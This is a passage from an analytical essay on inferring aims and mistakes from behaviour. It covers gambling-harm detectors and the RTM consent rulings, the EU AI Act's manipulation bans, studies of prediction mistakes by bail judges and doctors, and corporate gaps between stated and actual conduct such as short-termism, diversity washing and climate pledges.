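As with the Intent Assistant's nudges, the share of false alarms depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose that 2% of an operator's 10,000 customers are being harmed, which is 200 people. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 80% of them, or 160. If it also has 90% specificity, it correctly leaves alone 90% of the other 9,800 customers but flags the remaining 980. The share of flagged customers who are being harmed is

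160 / (160 + 980) ≈ 14%

This detector is much better than the published ones. If risk scores follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity correspond to an AUC of about 0.93. With an AUC of 0.729 and the same specificity, sensitivity would be only about 34%. A third detector in the table below uses a stricter threshold, so it flags fewer people in both groups.

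| Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmed customers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 34% | 90% | 68 | 980 | 6% |
| 50% | 98% | 100 | 196 | 34% |

In a sample like Auer and Griffiths's, where 26% of the players had a problem, 74% of the first detector's flags would be right.

A short message to 1,140 people may be worth the irritation if it reaches 160 who need it, but closing all their accounts would shut out 980 people who did not regret their gambling. An operator should therefore use the loose threshold for messages and the strict one for restrictions, as a chat assistant should for warnings and refusals. Staff should check the cases in between. The strict threshold still leaves 100 harmed customers with only a message.

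### What contact achieves

According to GREO's *Customer Interaction Repository Report*, in 2019 the British rules already put more emphasis on assessing whether contacting a customer works. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Norway. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 3,009 customers from the highest-spending 0.5% at the state operator, Norsk Tipping, to a phone call about their spending, a letter with the same kind of feedback, or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses (calculated from how much people staked and on which games) fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% among those not contacted.

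This is good evidence that a personal call can reduce spending with that operator. It is weaker evidence that a call reduces harm, because the researchers chose people by how much they spent, and some could no doubt afford it. Others may have moved their betting to another site.

Prompting people to set limits seems to do less. In a trial with Finnish customers of an online casino, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) found that a prompt made people much more likely to set a deposit limit but didn't reduce their losses. One possible reason is that people set limits well above what they would have spent anyway.

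Neither trial used a machine-learning model to choose whom to contact, so the results don't show whether such a model improves on a list of the biggest spenders. An operator could test this by flagging customers with the model and calling a random half of them. In its code, the Gambling Commission already suggests evaluating the approach by "trialling and measuring impact".

### The same signals in marketing

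An operator that can predict which customers will deposit again after a loss can offer them help or a bonus. Companies that rank posts by engagement face a similar conflict, but gambling customers can lose their savings. *Unmasking Risky Habits* cites research reporting that gambling sites use machine learning to support "sludges", design features that entice people into longer and riskier betting.

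A lawsuit by a man known as RTM revealed how Sky Betting & Gaming, one of the companies involved in the nine markers of harm, marketed to its customers. RTM, a customer who was a problem gambler until early 2019, argued that the company had profiled him and sent him targeted marketing that made him gamble and lose more. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports evidence that the company held about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer, such as their favourite time of day to gamble and whether they were "high value". One of its models predicted which customers who bet before matches might also bet during them. Another flagged "abnormally high activity customers", so that the company could improve its offers to them.

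A safety team would also want to see that second list. The company's profiles came mainly from customers' transactions, which are also the main data used to detect harm. The case concerns events between 2017 and 2019, before the current ban on marketing to customers with strong signs of harm.

### RTM in the courts

In January 2025, the High Court found that RTM had not validly consented to the marketing or to the tracking behind it. He had clicked the buttons, and Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he "wanted the direct marketing material – even perhaps craved it". But she held that data protection law requires consent of a fairly high quality, and that his consent came from the same craving as his gambling. She thought the decision might be finely balanced.

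The Court of Appeal overturned this decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court should judge these qualities from what the company told the customer and what choices it gave him, without investigating his state of mind. Otherwise, a company with an excellent consent process could break the law because of an addiction it had no way of knowing about. The same would apply to a wine merchant, or to any website whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer forced him to. Warby added that the law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, even irrational ones.

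Collins Rice required something close to a reflective preference, whereas the Court of Appeal accepts a stated preference if the company asked for it properly. Her standard describes RTM's situation better, but it is hard to see how a website could apply it to each visitor. The Court of Appeal's standard is workable but doesn't protect someone who fully understands the consent box and ticks it compulsively.

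The appeal judgment also leaves open the possibility that using someone's data is unfair, even with valid consent, if the company knew or should have known that a condition was overriding their will. The company had already conceded at trial that it could not rely on its own "legitimate interests" to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent* reports that the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection in Britain, revised the official guidance along these lines in August 2026.

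RTM's fairness claims still have to go back to the High Court, and he has appealed on the issue of consent. On 28 September, the UK Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal on some of his grounds in *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026).

A company whose duties depend on what it knows about a customer has a reason not to look too closely. A November 2026 ruling may strengthen that reason. The family of Luke Ashton, a gambler who died by suicide, had sued the operator of Betfair for negligence. Tupikova (2026), in *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*, reports that the court refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care that customers could sue over. Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, adds that the ruling narrowed the circumstances in which a court will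 treat an operator as having known about a customer's disorder. The main pressure to monitor customers therefore comes from the regulator, which can punish an operator for failing to do so even if no customer sues.

### What makes influence manipulative

None of these rulings settles whether the marketing was manipulative. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, whereas manipulation steers their choices without their understanding how. The weakness may be common, such as a tendency to accept the default option, or particular to one person, such as a habit of betting when lonely. The three writers worry about online profiling because it can be used to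 find individual weaknesses and exploit them at the right moment.

On this account, a bonus offer with clear terms that goes to every customer on Saturday morning is probably ordinary advertising. The same offer is manipulative if the operator sends it to a man at one in the morning, without telling him why, because a model predicts that he will deposit again after a loss.

Suppose, though, that the email is candid and says, "You have just lost £90, and people like you usually deposit again." That would put many people off, but a man with a strong compulsion might believe it and deposit anyway.

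The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that influence can be manipulative without being hidden. A guilt trip often works even when its target recognises it. Klenk considers influence manipulative when the manipulator chooses a method without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. By this definition, the candid email is manipulative if the company chose it only because it brings in deposits. So is much ordinary advertising, since few companies choose a jingle because it informs anyone, and critics could fairly call the definition too broad. It still seems the better account for gambling, because understanding a compulsion doesn't remove it.

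Protective messages have to meet the same standards. A false notice that the site is closing for maintenance might stop the man from depositing, but it would be paternalistic, and manipulative on both accounts.

### What the European Union bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains two bans on similar conduct, both in effect since February 2025. They don't apply to a British operator that serves only British customers.

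The first applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It covers a system only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, whether or not the company intended it. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

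To apply this to the bonus offered at one in the morning, a regulator would have to show that the man wouldn't have deposited without it, which is difficult for someone who deposits most nights. A company that had sent the offer to a random half of similar customers would have good evidence of its average effect, and marketing departments often run such tests.

The second ban applies to AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation and distorts behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It fits gambling better because the technique doesn't have to be hidden or deceptive. But the Act doesn't list addiction as a vulnerability. A severe gambling disorder might count as a disability, since the Act borrows a definition that includes long-term mental impairments, and serious debt might count as an economic situation. A customer who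 has only recently begun to chase his losses would probably fall outside the ban, although early detection is meant for people like him.

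## Whether bail judges and emergency doctors make mistakes or pursue other aims

Bail judges and emergency doctors are easier to check than the gambler, because law or medicine gives them an official aim and somebody later records how their decisions turned out. In New York City, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial was supposed to consider the risk that he would fail to appear in court. An emergency doctor is supposed to test patients who are likely to be having a heart attack. Software can predict both risks from the same files, so researchers can look for decisions that don't fit the official aim.

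When a judge's bail decision doesn't fit the official aim, she may have misjudged the defendant's risk. But she may also have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file, or she may care about something the aim leaves out, such as who will look after the defendant's children.

### The bail study

The best-known comparison is by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They started with about 1.46 million New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, of which 758,027 led to a decision about release. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict which defendants would miss court, using only information the judge had at the hearing, such as the current charge and earlier arrests.

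Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. In a simulation that used the model's predictions to decide whom to jail, crime (which here mainly means missing court) fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. The number in jail could instead fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

These are large gains, but part of the simulation is guesswork. A defendant in jail can't miss court, so nobody knows what he would have done if the judge had released him. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes using those of released defendants with similar files. If judges can spot signs of risk in the courtroom that aren't in the files, the people they jailed were riskier than the released defendants with similar files, and releasing them would have led to worse outcomes than the simulation shows.

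### What lenient judges reveal about strict ones

New York assigns cases to judges almost at random within a given courtroom and shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Some judges release many more people than others, and the behavior of those released by lenient judges shows what some of the people jailed by strict judges would have done.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 14 miss court. A researcher can take the lenient judges' 90 and have the model pick the 10 riskiest to jail. If 6 of those 10 missed court, then 12 of the other 80 did too, compared with 14 of the 80 released by strict judges. The model has done better at the same release rate, and the researcher didn't have to guess any outcomes, because the court recorded what all 90 people did.

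The comparison between the judge and the model has to use the same release rate, because a judge who dislikes jailing people will release more defendants and so have more missed hearings, even if she ranks defendants by risk just as well as the model. If she still has more missed hearings when both release 80 people, she is either worse at ranking defendants by risk or ranking them by something other than risk.

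The method can test only the effect of jailing more defendants than lenient judges do, not the effect of releasing defendants whom even those judges jail.

### The heart-attack study

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, made a similar comparison for emergency doctors deciding whether to test a patient for a heart attack (for example, with a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard). They built a model of each patient's risk, looked for testing decisions that didn't match the predicted risk, and used the patients' later health to judge whether the doctor or the model had been right.

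The study found that emergency doctors made errors in both directions when deciding whom to test. They tested patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and these patients didn't benefit. They also left high-risk patients untested, and some of these patients later had serious heart problems or died.

Missing outcomes are less of a problem here than in the bail study, because an untested patient can still have a heart attack. But a later death doesn't prove that a test would have helped, because the doctor may have seen that the patient was too frail for the treatment that usually follows a positive result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared patients who arrived on shifts when doctors happened to test more with those who arrived when doctors tested less. Staffing makes tests harder to get on some days of the week, regardless of how ill the patients are. If doctors had been skipping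 only people who couldn't benefit, extra testing would not have helped high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that the comparison confirmed both kinds of error.

It is hard to explain with a single motive why doctors test both too much and too little. Payment for each test could lead them to test too many people, but it wouldn't make them overlook the patients most at risk. The study instead attributes the pattern to errors of judgement. Doctors seemed to judge risk too simply and to give too much weight to typical signs of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

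A doctor with more than one aim could also produce some of the same pattern. She might test a healthy man of 40 because he is terrified, and skip a woman of 88 who has asked not to have more procedures. The comparison between shifts partly accounts for the woman's case, since a patient who refuses tests will refuse them on any shift. It doesn't account for the man's, because he may value the reassurance even if the test finds nothing.

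### Aims that the model leaves out

Kleinberg's team recognised that judges may have aims besides preventing missed hearings, and tested some of them. In their simulations, using the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, as well as racial disparities in jailing. A judge who mainly wanted to prevent violence, or to jail Black and white defendants at more similar rates, could therefore have done better by following it. This is a good reply for aims that researchers can measure, but not for an aim such as sparing parents of young children, because the data don't record which defendants have young children.

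A judge would be unlikely to announce some aims, such as protecting her reputation. Albright (2024) studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation shields the judge from blame. If a man she releases is arrested for a violent crime, she can point out that the algorithm favoured leniency. If so, some judges had been strict partly to protect their reputations, and comparing their decisions with a model that predicts only what defendants will do would make their caution look like an overestimate of the risk.

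### Rambachan's test for a mistake

It would be useful to have a test that works without knowing what the judge cares about. The economist Ashesh Rambachan derived one. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, models a judge who weighs two possible errors. Releasing someone who then misses court costs her a, and jailing someone who would have appeared costs her b, in whatever units she likes. If the probability that a defendant will miss court is p, releasing him costs her pa on average and jailing him costs (1 − p)b. She should release him when

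p ≤ b / (a + b)

A judge's threshold is higher the more she minds jailing people unnecessarily, and lower the more she minds missed hearings. An observer doesn't know a or b, and so doesn't know the threshold. But if the judge predicts accurately, everyone she releases has a risk at or below it, and everyone she jails has a risk at or above it. The people she releases from one group therefore can't be riskier on average than the people she jails from another. If they are, she has ranked some defendants in the wrong order, and no values of a and b can justify her choices.

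The rule applies only to defendants who are alike in every trait that affects a and b. It also needs a limit on how many of the jailed defendants could have missed court. In simplified form, the judge has made a prediction mistake if

failure rate of those released from group A > highest possible failure rate of those jailed from group B

Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants who have missed court before (group A) and 100 who have not (group B). All 200 defendants are the same age and race and face similar charges.

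| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 50 | 60 |
| Released and missed court | 20 (40%) | 5 (8%) |
| Jailed | 50 | 40 |
| Jailed but would have missed court | unknown | 5 to 10 (12.5% to 25%) |

The last figure comes from a lenient colleague who sees similar defendants. She released 95 of her 100 defendants from group B, and 10 of them missed court. If all five people she jailed would have missed court too, the total would be 15. Of the 60 people the strict judge released, 5 missed court, so at most 10 of the 40 people the strict judge jailed would have done so.

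The strict judge's threshold would have to be at least 40% to justify her releases from group A and at most 25% to justify jailing people from group B, which is impossible. If she jailed ten randomly chosen defendants she had released from group A, and released ten she had jailed from group B, she would prevent four missed hearings on average and cause at most 2.5, with the same number of people in jail. This would be better by her own standards, however lenient or strict they are.

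Either of two changes to the example would clear the judge of making a mistake. If there were no lenient colleague, all 40 people she jailed from group B might have missed court if released, and she might have sensed it in the courtroom. Or, if group A were under 25 and group B were older, she might think that jail does more harm to the young and accept a 40% risk for them but only a 20% risk for everyone else. Rambachan proves more generally that an observer usually can't show that a judge has made a mistake if her aims may depend on every recorded trait. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with inferring goals from behaviour, and getting around it requires someone to rule out some aims in advance.

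Rambachan also uses this framework to identify assumptions in the earlier studies. Kleinberg's team pooled all the judges' decisions, so their conclusions about mistakes assume that judges have the same aims and private information, and that those aims don't change from one defendant to the next. Research on medical testing, including the heart-attack study, usually assumes that a doctor weighs errors the same way for every patient. Rambachan's test examines each judge separately and allows the judge's aims to vary with some of the defendant's traits.

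### How many New York judges failed

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases in the same New York records, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. It sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and repeated the test under four assumptions about which traits a judge might care about for their own sake.

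| Traits that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who fail | After correction for chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The test can wrongly fail an accurate judge up to 5% of the time, so one or two of 25 accurate judges might fail by chance. After correcting for this, between five and eight judges still fail. The other judges may not be accurate either, because the limits on what jailed defendants would have done if released are loose and could hide many errors.

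Oddly, more judges fail in the last row, where the charge may matter, even though allowing a judge more aims should make the test easier to pass. This is probably because the researchers predicted risk and sorted defendants again for each version, so the rows don't compare exactly the same groups. Differences of one or two judges between rows therefore don't mean much.

The judges who failed tended to underreact to differences in risk. Suppose four in five defendants of one kind miss court, and one in five of another kind. The odds are 4 to 1 for the first and 1 to 4 for the second, a sixteenfold difference. A judge who puts the chances at two in three and one in three sees only a fourfold difference in the odds. She treats risky defendants as safer than they are and safe ones as riskier. The clearest violations all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and none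 of the judges failed when the researchers looked only at defendants in the middle.

Among the judges who failed before the correction, the typical judge made mistakes in at least a quarter to a third of her cases, depending on the assumed aims. Rambachan and Ludwig estimate that these mistakes were as bad, by her own standards, as a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the share of released defendants who miss court.

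This supports the 2018 study, but it isn't an independent replication. It uses the same city's data from the same years, and Jens Ludwig worked on both. He is also connected to the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which received funding from a non-profit agency to build an algorithm for New York City, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) disclose. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the same share of judges may not fail today. The finding would be more convincing if a different team reproduced it with newer data from another city.

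### When mercy looks like a mistake

A judge can also fail the test because the researchers were wrong about her aims. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but which the data don't include. These would distort the test's result only if they affected both the defendant's risk and the judge's willingness to jail him, in particular ways.

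Suppose that single parents miss more hearings because they can't find childcare, and that a judge is reluctant to jail them for their children's sake, so she knowingly releases some who are risky. If many of them fall into one recorded group, that group's failure rate will be high, and she will seem to have misjudged it. This error wouldn't arise if single parents were no more likely than anyone else to miss court, because releasing them wouldn't raise the group's failure rate.

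When a judge releases defendants who often fail to appear, the data can't show whether she misjudged the risk or chose to be lenient. One way to find out would be to ask her before the trial how likely she thinks each defendant is to appear. If she says 90% for a group in which 60% appear, she has made a mistake, but if she says 60% and releases them anyway, she is pursuing another aim. Courts could collect these estimates easily, although a judge who knew that someone would check them might start giving cautious answers.

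### What passing and failing say about a judge's values

If the assumptions about her aims are right, a judge who fails the test could do better by her own standards, whether those standards are good or bad. She is much like the student who had the wrong exam date.

A judge who passes the test may still have terrible values. Three of the four versions let a judge weigh errors differently by race, so a judge who needs far less evidence of risk to jail a Black defendant than a white one will pass them if she ranks the defendants within each race correctly by risk. The clearest violations mostly involved Black defendants, but that doesn't show prejudice, because the test compares defendants only with others of the same race.

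The test also can't show why a judge fails it. Rambachan says that such a judge is acting "as-if" her beliefs were wrong, and takes no position on the cause. She may misunderstand the statistics or overlook part of the file. But she may also know that a defendant is low-risk and jail him because she is tired and he was rude to her. That would be a lapse by her own standards, and enough such lapses could produce the same misranking. The test can't distinguish a factual mistake from weakness of will, even though it requires thousands of cases per judge and almost random assignment.

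### Who may set the aim

Rambachan suggests three ways to decide which traits a judge's aims may depend on. A researcher can follow the assumptions of earlier studies, rely on law or social norms about what ought not to count, or try several assumptions and see whether the answer changes. The third is the most informative, but only the second addresses what a judge is entitled to care about. If researchers rule out race because the law does, however, a judge who discriminates on purpose may fail the test, and they will have labelled her prejudice a prediction mistake.

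The choice of outcome matters at least as much. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed hearing or a new arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. When they let judges give separate weights to missed hearings, non-violent crime and violent crime, the figure was at least 20%. The judges' decisions were the same in both analyses, so a city that wanted to replace or defend its judges could get a higher or lower figure by changing the aim it assumed they had.

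Whether automation improves bail decisions also depends on the aim. Rambachan scored decisions by a weighted average of how many released defendants missed court and how many people the judge jailed. For some weights, completely replacing the error-prone judges made the worst-case score up to 25% worse. Using the algorithm only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk never worsened the score and improved it by up to 20%. But the data do not determine how many missed hearings are as bad as one unnecessary week in jail.

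In a democracy, that decision belongs to the legislature, and a judge who disagrees isn't entitled to substitute her own. Legislators may also decide that risk shouldn't determine who is released. Yale Scientific reported that New York's reform let people arrested for non-violent crimes go free without bail whatever their perceived risk. It quoted Julia Dressel, a critic of risk algorithms, who thinks pretrial decisions shouldn't depend on risk at all, because nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial. Under such a rule, a judge who releases a risky defendant is following the law, and a model that flags her is comparing her decision with an aim she no longer has.

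No legislature decides how much weight a patient should give to the risk of a heart attack. Doctors can say which patients are at risk and what a test can find, but a competent adult may refuse the test. If an 85-year-old man has heard the risks and wants to go home without the test, a model that scores his doctor only on survival will count respecting his decision as a missed heart attack.

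## Companies whose conduct departs from what they announce

A judge may pursue aims that the law leaves out, but she makes each bail decision herself. A company's conduct is the work of many people, and the people who write its promises are rarely the ones who would have to keep them. Suppose a supermarket chain announces that it will halve its food waste. A buyer keeps over-ordering because her boss complains about empty shelves. A store manager throws out food he could have discounted, because discounts lower the profit margin on which his bonus depends. Neither employee made the promise, gave in to temptation or had a change of mind.

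Even the people who make a promise together may not share one view. Imagine three directors voting on a climate target:

| | Halve emissions by 2030? | Would that require closing the coal plant? | Close the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board can adopt a target, agree that it requires closing a plant, and then vote to keep the plant open, even though each director is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analyse this kind of result in *Group Agency* (2011). An observer who treated the board as one person might call it weak-willed or insincere, though none of the directors is either.

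### Paying for one thing and hoping for another

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, collects cases in which organisations reward people for something other than what they say they want. One American insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. But customers complained when they got too little and usually kept quiet when they got too much.

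Suppose a surgeon's note fits two operations equally well, one insured for $600 and the other for $900. A clerk who pays $600 has a 50% chance of a complaint. If she pays $900, nobody complains, but the company overpays by $150 on average. She could write to the surgeon and ask, but the company also wanted most claims paid within two days. The clerks had an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", which new clerks soon learned.

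The annual pay rise made accuracy matter even less. Outstanding clerks got 5%, but each section could have at most two. Nearly everyone else got 4%, and someone guilty of gross negligence got 3%. Anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise.

For a clerk on $40,000, outstanding work is therefore worth an extra $400 in the first year. If 20 clerks compete equally hard for the two places, each can expect to gain $40 on average. Gross negligence costs the clerk $400, and a third late arrival costs $1,600. Clerks therefore have a much stronger financial incentive to arrive on time than to handle claims well.

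Kerr blames such arrangements partly on managers' preference for simple numbers and visible work. He also suspects hypocrisy in some cases. In many parts of the United States, he writes, defence lawyers largely paid for judges' election campaigns while prosecutors could not legally contribute, yet the candidates promised to be tough on crime.

In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) argue more charitably that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so it can make sense to reward one and hope for the other. The insurer presumably wanted payments to be both fast and accurate.

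Payment records alone can't show whether the insurer made a mistake, didn't care about accuracy or thought speed was worth the cost. Showing managers what the overpayments cost would help distinguish these explanations. If they then changed the pay rules, the old ones were probably a mistake, but if they kept them, accuracy was probably less important to them than they had said.

Better pay rules may not be enough to get the behaviour a company wants, though. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises later research for treating measurement and pay as sufficient. Kerr himself says that some employees will do a job well without any reward.

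### Why executives put the quarter first

Kerr's list of common follies includes hoping for long-term growth and environmental responsibility while rewarding quarterly earnings. Short-termism is the tendency to raise reported earnings and share prices now at the expense of later performance.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $50 each and is on course to earn 50 cents a share this quarter, as analysts expect. A research project would cost $2 million now and bring in $5 million later, in today's money, making the company worth $3 million more, or 3 cents a share. But the cost would reduce this quarter's earnings to 48 cents a share (ignoring tax). If investors reacted by marking the shares down 5%, an executive with 100,000 shares would lose $250,000 on paper for a long-run gain of $3,000.

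In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 companies and found that 78% would give up some economic value for smooth earnings. Their 2004 working paper reports that 55% would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing the analysts' forecast for the quarter.

Most of these executives thought that giving up some long-term value was better than reporting a small miss. They said that investors overreact to a small miss because investors assume any healthy company could have found another cent or two. This differs from present bias in a person, because the executives were responding to an incentive. They cited the share price and their own reputations more than their bonuses, so changing the bonus scheme might do little.

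Only about a tenth of the executives who received the survey replied, and those who did may not act as they say they would. They may also be repeating what they learned in business school. But people seldom invent unflattering admissions, so the answers are fairly good evidence that the pressure exists, though much weaker evidence of how much value companies lose. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) claims that the loss exceeds that from then-recent high-profile frauds, but a survey of attitudes can't measure the loss directly.

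### Estimating a company's time horizon from its words

Brochet, Loumioti and Serafeim (2015), in *Speaking of the short-term*, looked for short-termism in the calls executives hold with analysts after announcing earnings. They collected 70,042 transcripts of calls held by 3,613 companies between 2002 and 2008. For each company and year, they divided the number of short-term words, such as "weekly" and "quarter", by the number of long-term words, such as "year" and "outlook". They had asked students to rate the words and dropped ambiguous ones, such as "going forward".

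Companies with higher scores tended to have more short-term investors and to pay their executives more in shares than expected given their circumstances. They were more likely to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, spent less than expected on research and advertising, and earned a lower return on shareholders' money over the next two years. The link to lower spending came from the prepared presentation, not from the answers to analysts' questions.

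The score fits the behaviour expected of a short-termist company, but it is crude. It counts "last year" as long-term, and executives may talk about the quarter because they need to explain poor results. The right baseline also varies between countries. Hermes, Hooghiemstra and van Veen (2017), in *Focusing on the Short or Long term?*, found that Dutch companies emphasised the long term about as much as the short term in these calls, whereas American companies leaned towards the short term. A company that is typical by American standards might therefore look short-termist by Dutch ones.

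A newer measure of short-termism by the finance researcher Evgeny Lyandres uses language models instead of a word list. The models sort millions of passages from earnings calls by whether managers are discussing performance, strategy or activities, and a heavier emphasis on performance gives a company a higher score. Companies with higher scores invested less in research and equipment, produced less innovation and had lower long-run share returns.

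Some people doubt that anyone needs such tools, because investors already penalise short-termism. *How a Short-Term Strategy Can Backfire*, in strategy+business, summarises a 2012 working paper by Brochet's team, which found that short-termist companies pay more for capital and earn a lower return on their assets. If investors charge a company more for being short-sighted, its executives have a reason to look further ahead.

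But the executives in the survey expected punishment for missing a forecast to come much sooner, while the harm from neglecting research may appear after they have left. The poor long-run returns Lyandres found also suggest that investors are slow to notice. If they had noticed at once, the share price would have fallen then, and later returns needn't have been low. This doesn't prove that short-termism caused the poor results, because a company in trouble may both talk about the current quarter and do badly afterwards.

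### Diversity statements and workforce data

In *Diversity Washing* (2024), Baker, Larcker and colleagues compared what American public companies said about diversity with whom they employed. They counted words about diversity, equity and inclusion in official filings from 2008 to 2021, which gave 47,334 observations, each of one company in one year. The workforce figures came from Revelio Labs, which collects online profiles and estimates people's sex and race from their names and locations. Baker and colleagues defined a company's diversity as the share of its American employees who were women or not white.

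Each year they ranked companies on both measures and calculated

gap = percentile for diversity talk − percentile for workforce diversity

A company at the 75th percentile for talk and the 25th for diversity has a gap of 50. Baker and colleagues call any company with a gap above zero a "diversity washer".

More diverse companies talked about diversity more, but differences in the workforce explained less than 1% of the differences in talk. Diversity washers also had about 38% higher odds of incurring penalties for discrimination, which would raise a 2.6% chance of a penalty in a given year to about 3.6%. Yet the rating agency Refinitiv scored their social and environmental conduct about 12% higher than that of other companies, and another agency, Sustainalytics, scored it about 1.5% higher. Funds that invest on social and environmental grounds held about 10% more of their shares.

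Baker and colleagues looked at later years to test whether the companies were simply announcing plans they had not yet carried out. The diverse share of junior staff at diversity washers fell relative to similar companies, by about 0.7 percentage points after one year and 1.4 after three. Across the whole workforce, the relative decline in the first year was about 0.07 points. This counts against the idea that the talk predicted better hiring, although the whole-workforce decline is too small to matter much.

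A bigger problem is that the gap compares two rankings, so about half of all companies will have a gap above zero even if all of them are honest. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off at zero has no special economic meaning. The rankings are also sensitive to tiny changes in wording. The median company used three diversity words a year and a company at the 75th percentile used eight, so five extra words could move a company up 25 percentile points.

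The workforce estimates may also be wrong for companies with many manual workers, who are less likely to have online profiles. Many of the results lose statistical significance when each company is compared with itself over time instead of with others in its industry. The study is good evidence that diversity talk was a poor guide to a company's workforce, but it would be unfair to accuse a particular company based on its score.

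The score can't show that anyone meant to mislead, either. A personnel department may sincerely want a more diverse workforce while the managers who hire are paid to fill posts quickly. The incentives have also changed since 2021. The US government turned against many diversity programmes in 2025, and a lot of companies cut this language from their filings, so a company that says little may now be hiding its efforts from hostile officials.

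### Official values and employee reviews

Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull (2020) compared companies' official values with employees' opinions in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* They took the values from the websites of more than 500 large companies, most of them American. They used software to find passages about the same values in employees' reviews on Glassdoor and to judge whether each passage was positive or negative.

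For each of nine common values, researchers measured whether companies that listed it got better reviews on it. The correlations were all very weak, and four were negative, including those for collaboration and diversity. A job applicant who sees collaboration among a company's listed values therefore learns almost nothing about whether people there work well together.

Reviews are also statements, from people who chose to write them, and someone who has just lost a promotion may rate her employer poorly on everything. A company may also list a value because it falls short on that value. If managers adopt "collaboration" after years of feuding between departments, we would expect poor reviews at first. Repeating the comparison a few years later, as Baker and colleagues did with hiring, would show whether the reviews had improved.

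### Climate pledges and emissions

Climate pledges are easier to check than values if they include a figure and a date, but many don't. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke (2024) trained a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and decide whether each was specific. Their "cheap talk" index is the share of commitments that are not specific. A report with 20 commitments, 14 of them vague, scores 0.7. Companies with higher scores had faster-growing emissions and more negative press coverage. But the index can't detect a specific promise that a company doesn't intend to keep.

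Checking whether a company met a target requires waiting for the deadline. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. About 60% met their targets, 9% missed them, and 31% stopped reporting on them. The media covered only three of the failures, and the researchers found no significant reaction from investors. Announcing the targets had improved the companies' press coverage and environmental ratings, and those that missed them faced little penalty.

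Emissions figures can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose a company emitted 10 million tonnes in 2020 and promises to halve that by 2030. By 2025 it emits 7 million, which is ahead of a steady path to 5 million. But it has sold a power station that emitted 2 million tonnes a year and still runs under its new owner. The company's remaining operations emitted 8 million tonnes in 2020, so their emissions have fallen by only 12.5%, half of what a steady path would require. A language model that extracts the target and the latest total from annual reports will miss this unless it also looks for asset sales.

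Investment gives an earlier warning, because a company that plans to emit less in 2035 has to pay for new equipment well before then. But it is harder to interpret. Low spending may mean that the company has abandoned its pledge or that it is waiting for a permit, and an oil company may label ordinary maintenance as green.

### Companies that write for machines

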